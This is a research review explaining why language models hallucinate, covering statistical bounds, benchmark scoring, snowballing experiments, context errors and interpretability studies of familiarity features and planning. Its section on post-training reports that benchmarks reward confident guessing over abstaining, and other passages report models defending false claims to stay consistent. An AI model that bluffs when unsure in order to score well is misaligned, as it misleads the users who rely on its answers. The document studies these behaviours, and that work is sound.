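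Kalai and colleagues suspect that invented references also come from poor representation, since a database filled from the same training text would store titles more reliably than a neural network does. They also attribute errors to questions that take too much computation for any system, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message. Other questions differ from the training text in a misleading way, so a model may get them wrong, as with whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Finally, a model can repeat errors from its training text, a cause the theorems leave out because they assume the text has no errors.

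### What the proofs assume, and what they leave open

Both proofs treat a language model as a probability distribution over whole texts, regardless of how a program draws from it, so neither relies on left-to-right generation. The *Nature* version keeps the preprint's central inequality, but its wording can make the result seem to depend on generation order. Kalai and colleagues write there that next-word prediction creates the pressure to hallucinate, although in their methods section the term just means the chain rule, which holds for any distribution.

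A diffusion language model fitted to the same text is therefore subject to the same bound. Kalai and colleagues note that the bound holds even when the probability a model assigns to a text is hard to compute, as it may be for a diffusion model. If the diffusion model matches the text well, δ is small and the model must generate about as many false birthdays as an autoregressive model would. A poor match weakens the bound, but that alone is no reason to expect more correct dates.

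The same applies to an energy-based model that samples answers in proportion to how well they score. A model that searches for the single best-scoring answer does not match the distribution of text, so the bound may not apply to it. But it would do no better on a birthday missing from its training data, because nothing in that data could have taught it to score the right date above the other 364. It could abstain when no answer scores well enough, and an autoregressive model could abstain when no answer is probable enough.

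A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, because abstention raises δ. If a model always answers "I don't know" to a question that its sources would have answered with a date, it puts all its probability on a text that almost never occurs in the training distribution. δ is then close to 1, and the lower bound falls to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to stronger claims, they describe a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it would be a poor chatbot.

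Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could also avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration in some other way. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a calibrated model with enough missing mass must innovate, and a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if it also stops the model from making new statements.

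Das and Srivastava also found a weakness in one of the 2023 results. Kalai and Vempala had proved a version of the bound that needs fewer assumptions, but it weakens as the training set grows. If there are a million unseen statements for every fact, this version no longer implies any hallucination once the training set reaches about a million documents, far fewer than developers use. A large enough training set might therefore have eliminated hallucination. Das and Srivastava proved limits that don't weaken in this way, so more data cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

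This equivalence between innovating and hallucinating depends heavily on how the framework defines a fact. Das and Srivastava point out that a fact is any statement the source can produce, so for a model trained on samples of Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, so a model can never infer a new truth from what it has read. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for much else. Kalai and Vempala give the example of 17 < 124398, which perhaps nobody had written down but which anyone can see is true. They also concede that if some people always eat the same lunch, a model could learn the habit and hallucinate less.

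Both theorems also assume a world that doesn't change and training examples drawn independently. Most departures from these ideal conditions, such as errors in the training text, should make hallucination more common. But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some could make it rarer, for example if a document containing several facts helps the model get each of them right. The bounds are therefore best read as explaining one cause of error, not as predicting the error rate of any released model.

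### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but finished chatbots still invent facts. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks, most of which reward a lucky guess but not "I don't know", as right-or-wrong rewards do in training. A model that can search the web still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks that feature in prominent leaderboards or have their own, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so "I don't know" may still score less than a partly false answer. Developers use such scores to choose their data, architectures and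 training methods, so selecting a new architecture by the same scores would also favor guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state how the grader will treat errors. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has probability *c* of being right, answering beats abstaining when

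$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* gives *c*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *c*)*t*, which simplifies to *c* > *t*, so the break-even confidence is *t*.

At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should give it. At 70% the expected score is −0.2 points, so the model should abstain, and at exactly 75% both choices have the same expected score. Guessing a birthday at random would score about −2.99 points on average. A threshold of zero removes the penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

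Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for a method that reduces hallucination, using four leading models and SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. In this method, a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, in Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a one-point penalty for errors, the method raised the average score of all four models, in Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.55.

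It also appeared to help when the instructions said errors carried no penalty. Abstaining is pointless in that case, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. That result therefore supports a different method from the one that lowered accuracy under ordinary grading.

Stating the rule can change a model's behaviour considerably. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions under ordinary instructions but on only 1.5% when told to make its best guess, and its accuracy rose from 16% to 22%, slightly above o4-mini's. But models followed the rule poorly when errors carried large penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four leading models scored below zero without the two-answer method, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Developers would probably have to train models to use the rule as well as state it in the question.

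The experiment shows which behaviour each scoring system rewards, but it doesn't show that past scoring systems caused today's models to guess. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring systems and comparing them. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that leaves it out is closer to ordinary use. A model that abstains well when told the penalty for an error might still misjudge how much an error matters to someone who asks a question without stating one.

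### The argument from computability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a stronger conclusion with a different argument. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the correct output for every input. They prove that no language model can learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes hallucinate.

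Such proofs use diagonalisation. They start with a numbered list of every possible language-model program and a numbered list of every possible question. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as one that program 1 doesn't give, the correct answer to question 2 as one that neither program 1 nor program 2 gives, and so on. Program 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every question after it, and every other program on the list is likewise wrong on infinitely many questions.

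This argument doesn't depend on the order of generation either. It requires only that the model is a computer program, so it applies to diffusion models, energy-based models and world models. It even applies to Kalai and colleagues' program with a database and a calculator. The two groups disagree about that program because Kalai and colleagues accept "I don't know" as a valid answer, while Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the correct one as a hallucination.

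*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the proof that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations, even by writing out its reasoning, and so needs outside help from retrieved documents or people. The first claim follows from the theorem, but the case for retrieval doesn't, because a model combined with a document store is still a computer program and must also fail on infinitely many questions. Retrieval may still be very useful for other reasons.

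Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and strengthen the theorem but deny that it explains the errors of real chatbots. They object that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. Suppose half of all questions asked are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions longer than 20 characters, but together they make up only about one in a million of those asked. A model that failed on all of them and no others would satisfy the theorem, but users would rarely see an error.

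A training method can provably make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, whatever the correct answers are, given enough error-free training data drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. It memorises every question and answer in the training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, because with enough data almost every question has already appeared, so the missing mass is close to zero.

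Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data required is enormous. With 27 characters, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and memorising an answer to each would take vastly more text than the 20 trillion tokens of a large training run. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case unless it assumes something about language or the world. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect reliable chatbots soon. It does establish that when a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the limits of computation that Xu and colleagues identified.

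## Controlled experiments on how false statements start and spread

The statistical bounds explain why a model that never learned a birthday may invent one, but not what it writes next. If one false statement makes others more likely, a long answer could contain errors that missing knowledge alone would not cause. Researchers test this by changing one thing, such as a fact in the model's own answer, and comparing what follows. The experiments below can help separate the effects of knowledge, context, training and type of network. They cannot show whether another order of generation would do better, because every model tested generates text from left to right.

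### Models that defend a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, one whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and one whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models almost always answered "yes" or "no" first and then justified the answer. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%.

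For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.) Yet when Zhang and colleagues asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models made these claims to stay consistent with their opening word, rather than because they lacked the relevant knowledge.

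The percentages depend on how the questions were built. Every number in the first set was prime, so "no" was always the right reply to a follow-up question about its factors. A model that leaned towards "no" would have seemed to recognise its mistakes. Within each of the other sets, every question also had the same correct answer, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often either model was wrong in general use.

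Zhang and colleagues trace the first error to the amount of computation the questions need. A transformer probably cannot test a large number for primality in the single pass that produces its first token, so a model that opens with "yes" or "no" has to guess. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason first, and average error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 still made 58 errors with this prompt, and in 55 of them it made a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 changed little.

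### Whether the model knew the answer

An error counts as snowballing in this sense only if the model contains the information needed to avoid it. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether models contain that information for obscure facts. They put 200 SimpleQA questions to three models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which reasons before it answers, and the smaller ALLaM-2-7B. They kept 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. In each answer, they replaced the wrong fact with the right one, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there.

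When Sadi and colleagues inserted the correct fact in place of the first error, the share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different wrong fact had a similar effect, so the fall is not strong evidence that the first error had caused many of the later ones. On the 97 answers where the model continued in both conditions, 45% had a further error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the researchers asked each question afresh, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases. The errors therefore came mostly from a lack of knowledge, unlike the errors about prime numbers that Zhang and colleagues studied, where the models were able to give the right answer.

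The selection of answers could account for much of the fall. Sadi and colleagues kept only answers that built on a wrong fact, so nearly all of them already contained further errors before any edit. Any edit makes the model write a new continuation, and they did not select these new continuations for errors. They accept that some of the later claims may have been separate inventions that became rarer just because the opening changed. Rewording the text while leaving the wrong fact in place would have helped to settle this. The study does show that the models did not recover on their own, since none of the 111 original answers corrected itself.

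Other first errors occur even when the model has the facts. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist and offer two similar candidates, with a decisive detail that rules one out. In their example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" must be Enrico Fermi rather than Albert Einstein, but the mention of relativity may still bias a model towards Einstein. They also asked about the decisive detail separately for each candidate.

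Claude Sonnet 4.6, when allowed little reasoning, chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. That share ranged from 36% to 80% for the other models and settings. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and setting produced no errors. The models could compare two profiles they were given, but did not reliably recall the same facts from the names alone.

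Longer reasoning helped some models far more than others. It cut Claude's error rate from 24% to 6% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 37% to 11%, but GPT-5.2's only from 12% to 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate rose from 2.5% to 3.2%, but its scores are hard to compare with the others' because Gemini helped write the questions.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are common in the training text and outweigh rarer but relevant ones. A simple preference for famous names does not fit their data, because the wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of all questions but in only 45% to 57% of those the models got wrong. They suspect more specific associations, such as between a person and an award, but could not inspect the commercial models' training data to check.

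### How errors change over a long answer

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and checked each statement against Wikipedia and Google. In biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of statements were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. LeCun's formula assumes a fixed error rate, so it would predict no change in this percentage. The drop means that something makes later statements less reliable.

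Zhao and colleagues found little sign of snowballing, which would have explained the decline. They falsified the first sentence of each biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day, and had GPT-4o write the rest. After a false opening, 91.2% of the later statements were correct, compared with 90.8% after the original one. A false statement made the next one slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect then disappeared. This is a mild test, because little else in a biography depends on the exact birth date. Snowballing was more likely to appear in the work of Sadi and colleagues, because they chose answers in which the model had built on its error.

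GPT-4o wrote 200 words about a person's career equally accurately whether 100 or 400 words about their early life came first, so length alone was not the cause either. It was less accurate when it had to say more about one subject. When it wrote 400 words each on early life and career, 86.0% of its statements were correct, compared with 88.3% when it covered both in 400 words. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs short of them. A model with the same knowledge would have the same problem whatever order it wrote in, although one that could stop early or leave gaps would do better.

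Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, is much more pessimistic, concluding that errors snowball faster in bigger models and that autoregressive generation itself is the cause. Chakrabarti tested eleven open models from three families, Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama and Ai2's OLMo, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The study used Claude to extract the claims from each answer and check them, mostly by searching the web, and then used a statistical model to estimate the error rate at the start of an answer and its relative rise by the end. As models got larger, the starting error rate fell by a factor of up to seven, while the relative rise grew by a factor of up to 39.

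A relative rise can be large simply because the starting rate is small. Multiplying the starting rate by one plus the relative rise gives the error rate at the end of an answer, which matters more to a reader. For the Qwen3 models, the results are:

| Parameters | Biographies, start → end | General topics, start → end | Subjects from real chats, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97% → 99% | 63% → 72% | 89% → 92% |
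| 1.7 billion | 90% → 95% | 38% → 57% | 66% → 88% |
| 4 billion | 67% → 92% | 27% → 49% | 59% → 82% |
| 8 billion | 42% → 69% | 21% → 42% | 50% → 87% |
| 14 billion | 16% → 36% | 19% → 34% | 54% → 70% |
| 32 billion | 14% → 45% | 11% → 28% | 45% → 85% |

In all three families and on all three kinds of prompt, the largest model makes fewer errors at the end of its answers than the smallest. On biographies and general topics, the 32-billion-parameter model is more accurate at the end of an answer than the 1.7-billion model is at the start. However, the 32-billion model is less accurate at the end than the 14-billion one on biographies and on subjects from real chats, where accuracy at the end improves little with size. Still, the table does not support the paper's opening statement that "bigger language models are less reliable."

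The 39-fold figure compares the 1.7-billion and 32-billion models on biographies. The smaller model starts with 90% of its claims wrong, so its error rate could rise by at most 11% in relative terms. The odds of an error, which have no such limit, multiply by 2.3 for the smaller model and 5.2 for the larger one over the course of a biography, so the effect is about twice as strong in the larger model, not 39 times. On biographies, this multiplier is smaller for the largest Llama and OLMo models than for the smallest. On general topics, it grows with size in all three families, so larger models seem to lose more of their initial advantage there. But if models first state the facts they are most certain of, as Zhao and colleagues found, larger models would show this pattern even without snowballing, because they have more such facts to start with.

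Chakrabarti also measured how often one false claim follows another. The main analysis uses only answers with both true and false claims, to avoid comparing easy subjects with hard ones. In Qwen3-0.6B, a claim was false 74% of the time after a true claim and 80% after a false one, a ratio of 1.08. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 29% and 50%, a ratio of 1.71. The ratio rises with model size, but the difference between the two rates stays at about 20 percentage points from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. False claims may also cluster because neighbouring claims tend to concern the same part of a subject. If a model knows an actor's films but not their childhood, its false claims will cluster even if none of them causes another.

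The strongest evidence for a causal effect is an intervention on the next-token probabilities. Chakrabarti compares the model with a larger one from the same family, the reference. For each candidate token *x*, their disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{model}}(x) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

Suppose the model gives each of two dates a probability of 50%, while the reference gives them 90% and 10%. The disagreements are −0.59 and 1.61. Weighted by the model's probabilities, their mean is 0.51 and their variance is 1.21. Chakrabarti treats the mean as the gap in knowledge and the variance as the *risk* of drawing a bad token. Once the model draws such a token, it has to continue from there. The model's uncertainty jumps at the first false claim but falls back within about one token, while its disagreement with the reference lasts several tokens. Methods that detect hallucinations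 from a model's own uncertainty may therefore miss the later errors.

The intervention acted wherever the model gave too little probability to a token that the reference strongly favoured. It made tokens with unusually high or low disagreement less likely, which reduced the variance of the disagreement without changing its mean. Across six models, it removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. In Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims fell from 35% to 13%. Increasing the variance did not help in the four models where Chakrabarti could test it properly, so disturbing the text was not enough by itself to reduce false claims.

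These figures are an upper limit, as Chakrabarti acknowledges, because a stronger model guided the weaker one throughout and each percentage comes from the best of several settings, chosen afterwards. Four of the six models also contributed only about 20 answers each. The runs used a temperature of 1, so some of the benefit may have come from drawing fewer unlikely tokens. Still, the result shows that better choices among next tokens can prevent many errors without changing the order of generation.

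A narrower version of the test is less convincing. Chakrabarti intervened only between one false claim and the next, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But the test used only cases where the second claim had been false, so generating the text again would have made some of them true by chance. In Qwen3-8B's mixed answers, half of the claims that follow a false one are true without the intervention, while the intervention prevented only 33% to 39% of that model's second false claims.

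### Errors already in the context

Inserting errors directly avoids many of these selection problems. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task that needs no outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one of the words and must add that word's number to a running total. Most models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

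Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the history of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a clean history, got worse after a faulty one.

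With reasoning training, earlier errors no longer lowered accuracy on this task. Qwen3 models that write out their thinking were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result rather than a likely continuation. Or the models may have ignored their past answers, since the system deletes earlier thinking and the new thinking did not refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns helped models that do not write out their reasoning, but asking models to check their earlier totals did not reliably help, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

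Reasoning models are more easily misled when the context contains a failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models wrong solutions to problems in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On hard problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41%, although thinking models from the same family had ignored their past errors in the adding task. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 18%. The strongest models were much less affected. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall. The AIME result is based on only ten problems, with 16 attempts at each.

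Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions also resembled the structure of the wrong draft more closely than solutions they wrote from scratch did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that attention-based networks lack a way to reset their reasoning. However, they did not compare networks with and without attention, and training alone reduced the problem. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh whenever it found an error in a draft raised its accuracy with a wrong draft from 18% to 41%, though the model then made less use of correct drafts.

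How well reasoning models recover from their own errors also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that they recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on some tasks that reward step-by-step work. Even so, they recovered only 23% of the time on a set of visual puzzles, and the ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test. *FoE* (2026) traced how errors branch through long chains of reasoning and found that reflection removed very few of them. Models often began to reconsider a step, then continued with the original faulty logic.

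### Swapping the network

If attention makes models follow whatever is in their context, a network without attention should repeat fewer errors. Sadi and colleagues tested this in the other half of *From Architecture to Output* by comparing five pairs of models, each with a transformer from the Pythia family and a Mamba state-space model of similar size. Both families learned from the same dataset and used the same tokenizer.

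In the largest pair, with 2.8 billion parameters each, each model answered three of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly. On 182 questions, both models gave false answers. This fits Kalai and colleagues' theory that errors about rare facts do not depend on the type of network, but a real difference might not show in scores so close to zero.

Pythia and Mamba models differed in how often they repeated a falsehood that Sadi and colleagues planted in the context. The researchers took 111 better-known facts, such as the capital of Australia, and hid a false version of each among true statements about other things. They varied the length of the text and the position of the false statement to make 666 test items. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood on 650 of them and the largest Mamba on 566. The gap was far wider between the models with 1.4 billion parameters, where Pythia repeated it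 on 648 items and Mamba on 186. When a Mamba model did not repeat the falsehood, it usually gave the true answer.

The difference remained on facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without any context, so it was not simply due to Mamba having learned more facts. Mamba could also read the planted lines. When the text contained a true fact that the largest Mamba had not learned, the model gave that fact in 7 of 8 cases. Mamba may still read a line less reliably when the line conflicts with something it has learned, since state-space models are known to be weaker at copying from context. In long texts, Mamba followed the planted line 87% of the time when the line came last but only 63% when it came in the middle, whereas Pythia followed it at least 94% of the time in any position.

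The type of network therefore affects how a model treats errors in its context, at least in small base models. However, Pythia and Mamba differ in more than attention, and Mamba's resistance to errors did not grow steadily with model size. The prompts contained worked examples that told the models to answer only from the text, so Pythia was following the instruction when it repeated a falsehood, and Mamba was not when it gave the true answer. By the definitions used here, Mamba was more factual but less steerable than Pythia. A model that behaved like Mamba would be better at resisting a false document, but it might also keep giving an outdated answer after a user had supplied the correct one.

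## What inspection of the networks shows about knowledge, planning and steering

In behavioural experiments, researchers can only infer from a model's output why it invented a birthday when it could have abstained. With access to the network, they can read the numbers it computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. This tests more directly whether autoregressive models plan ahead and whether developers can control them by changing those numbers. It can also reveal whether a model that invents a fact had some internal sign that it didn't know the answer.

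### Reading and changing hidden states

At each token, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Gemma-4-12B, one of Google's open models, the list has 3,840 numbers. A *feature* is a pattern in these numbers that matches something a person can describe, such as basketball or a familiar name. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction *v*, a list of numbers of the same length as the hidden state.

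The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average hidden state for one group of inputs from the average for another. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on famous names and (1, 2) on made-up ones. The difference is *v* = (2, −1). Multiplying each hidden state by *v*, number by number, and adding the results gives 5 for the average famous name and 0 for the average made-up one, so a score above the midpoint, 2.5, suggests a famous name. A rule that predicts a property from a hidden state is called a *probe*, though researchers more often train probes on labelled examples.

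The same direction can change the hidden state *h*. Researchers add it with a chosen strength *a*:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + a\,v$$

With *a* = 1, the average made-up name moves from (1, 2) to (3, 1), where the famous names are. This is called activation steering. If the model now answers as if the name were famous, the direction influences its output. A probe alone can't establish that, because a hidden state may contain information that later layers never use.

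When researchers don't know which features to look for, they can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of many thousands. They then label each direction by the texts that activate it.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got none. In the middle layers, they found one feature that was active mainly on known names of all four kinds and another that was active mainly on unknown ones. When each title was presented as a Beatles song, "Yellow Submarine" activated the first feature and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the second.

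Raising the unknown-name feature made the smallest model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made later parts of the network attend less to the name, and the model normally uses that attention to retrieve facts about the name. The effects were weaker in two larger models. Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, but the features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed in the base model.

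In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the network, used it to work out which features had led to an answer, and tested the result by changing those features in the real model. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised that it had no record of such a person. The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known names suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When they activated the known-name features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

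This mechanism can misfire. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that Karpathy didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues reconstructed the error as follows:

1. The question activates the "can't answer" features by default.
2. Karpathy's name activates some of the known-name features, though more weakly than Jordan's does.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model doesn't know a paper by Karpathy.
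4. The model then has to name something, and picks a well-known paper from Karpathy's field, deep learning.

When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-name features, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

The Karpathy error arose because recognising a name is not the same as knowing the fact in question. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested both in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Given one famous and one made-up name, a probe scored the famous one higher about 99% of the time or more, even in the smallest model. But the largest model described only 19 of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the smallest did so for none. The four models together declined to answer twice in 2,520 attempts, although a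 third of the athletes were made up.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) likewise concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. These states may also contain some information about truth. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active on text about undisclosed or unknown things and that ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 73% of the time.

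Models also differ in whether they act on the familiarity signal. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, compared the largest model tested from each of four families. Gemma-4-12B declined 44% of the time on real names and 62% on made-up ones, while the other three never declined in 1,600 answers each. Since all four are autoregressive, the difference more likely comes from post-training than from autoregression. Gemma's refusals also depended on more than its knowledge, since it declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about real cities.

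Brzezinka then steered Gemma along a familiarity direction. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way cut refusals on obscure and made-up athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies for them. Random pushes of the same size often garbled the text but never caused a refusal, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the effect. Brzezinka acknowledges that the experiment shows the direction can control refusal but does not show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it. The experiment also changed the hidden state throughout the answer, not only while the model was reading the question.

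Anthropic's account also has gaps. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that hallucination also depends on the kind of fact, or relation, rather than only on the name. For some relations, one fixed linear formula turns the hidden state for any subject into roughly the right answer. Such a formula also gives an answer for a subject the model has never encountered. Across 15 relations, four models invented answers about made-up subjects more often when such a formula fitted better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84, but this doesn't establish that the formula causes the inventions.

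None of these studies measures how often a misfire causes hallucinations in ordinary use. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes and describe them as existence proofs. The Karpathy case is good evidence that a familiar name can switch off a refusal that should have happened. Estimating how common this is would require tracing a random sample of errors from real conversations, including errors the method can't explain.

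### Choosing a word before writing towards it

LeCun wrote in his original list of opinions that autoregressive models neither plan nor reason. Rhyming couplets offer a simple test of whether they plan. A model could start the second line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. In a random sample of 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found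 features for a planned word in only about half the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed the plan.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model has a plan only if the plan causes a particular later word and shapes the words before it to fit. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen3-14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them corrected many errors. Models below 14 billion parameters could often work out the later word but didn't use it to choose the earlier one, so they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

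Couplets were harder for the Qwen3 models. Steering the larger ones towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, while Qwen3-14B rhymed 60% of couplets correctly without steering. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in Qwen3-14B.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that implicit planning is universal. They steered the models at a single token at the end of the first line. Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "night" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model finish the line again. It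 still tended to produce the intended rhyme, so the earlier words in the second line must have made it more likely.

A difference between the two tests could explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the line, so it could reach the new rhyme whatever words came before. Maar and colleagues removed every cue except those words, which makes their test more sensitive. But a model can pass it by writing a few words that lead into the rhyme, such as "bathed in a golden", without planning the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen also found some features that set up short phrases such as "in the night". Planning a few words ahead would fit both sets of results.

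Changing the last word of the first line is also a weak test of planning, because a model that doesn't plan would still use that word when it reached the rhyme, so its rhyme would change too. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore tested the line break separately by replacing its hidden state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time, though the figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, even though a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state there. Those models kept using the last word of the first line instead. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

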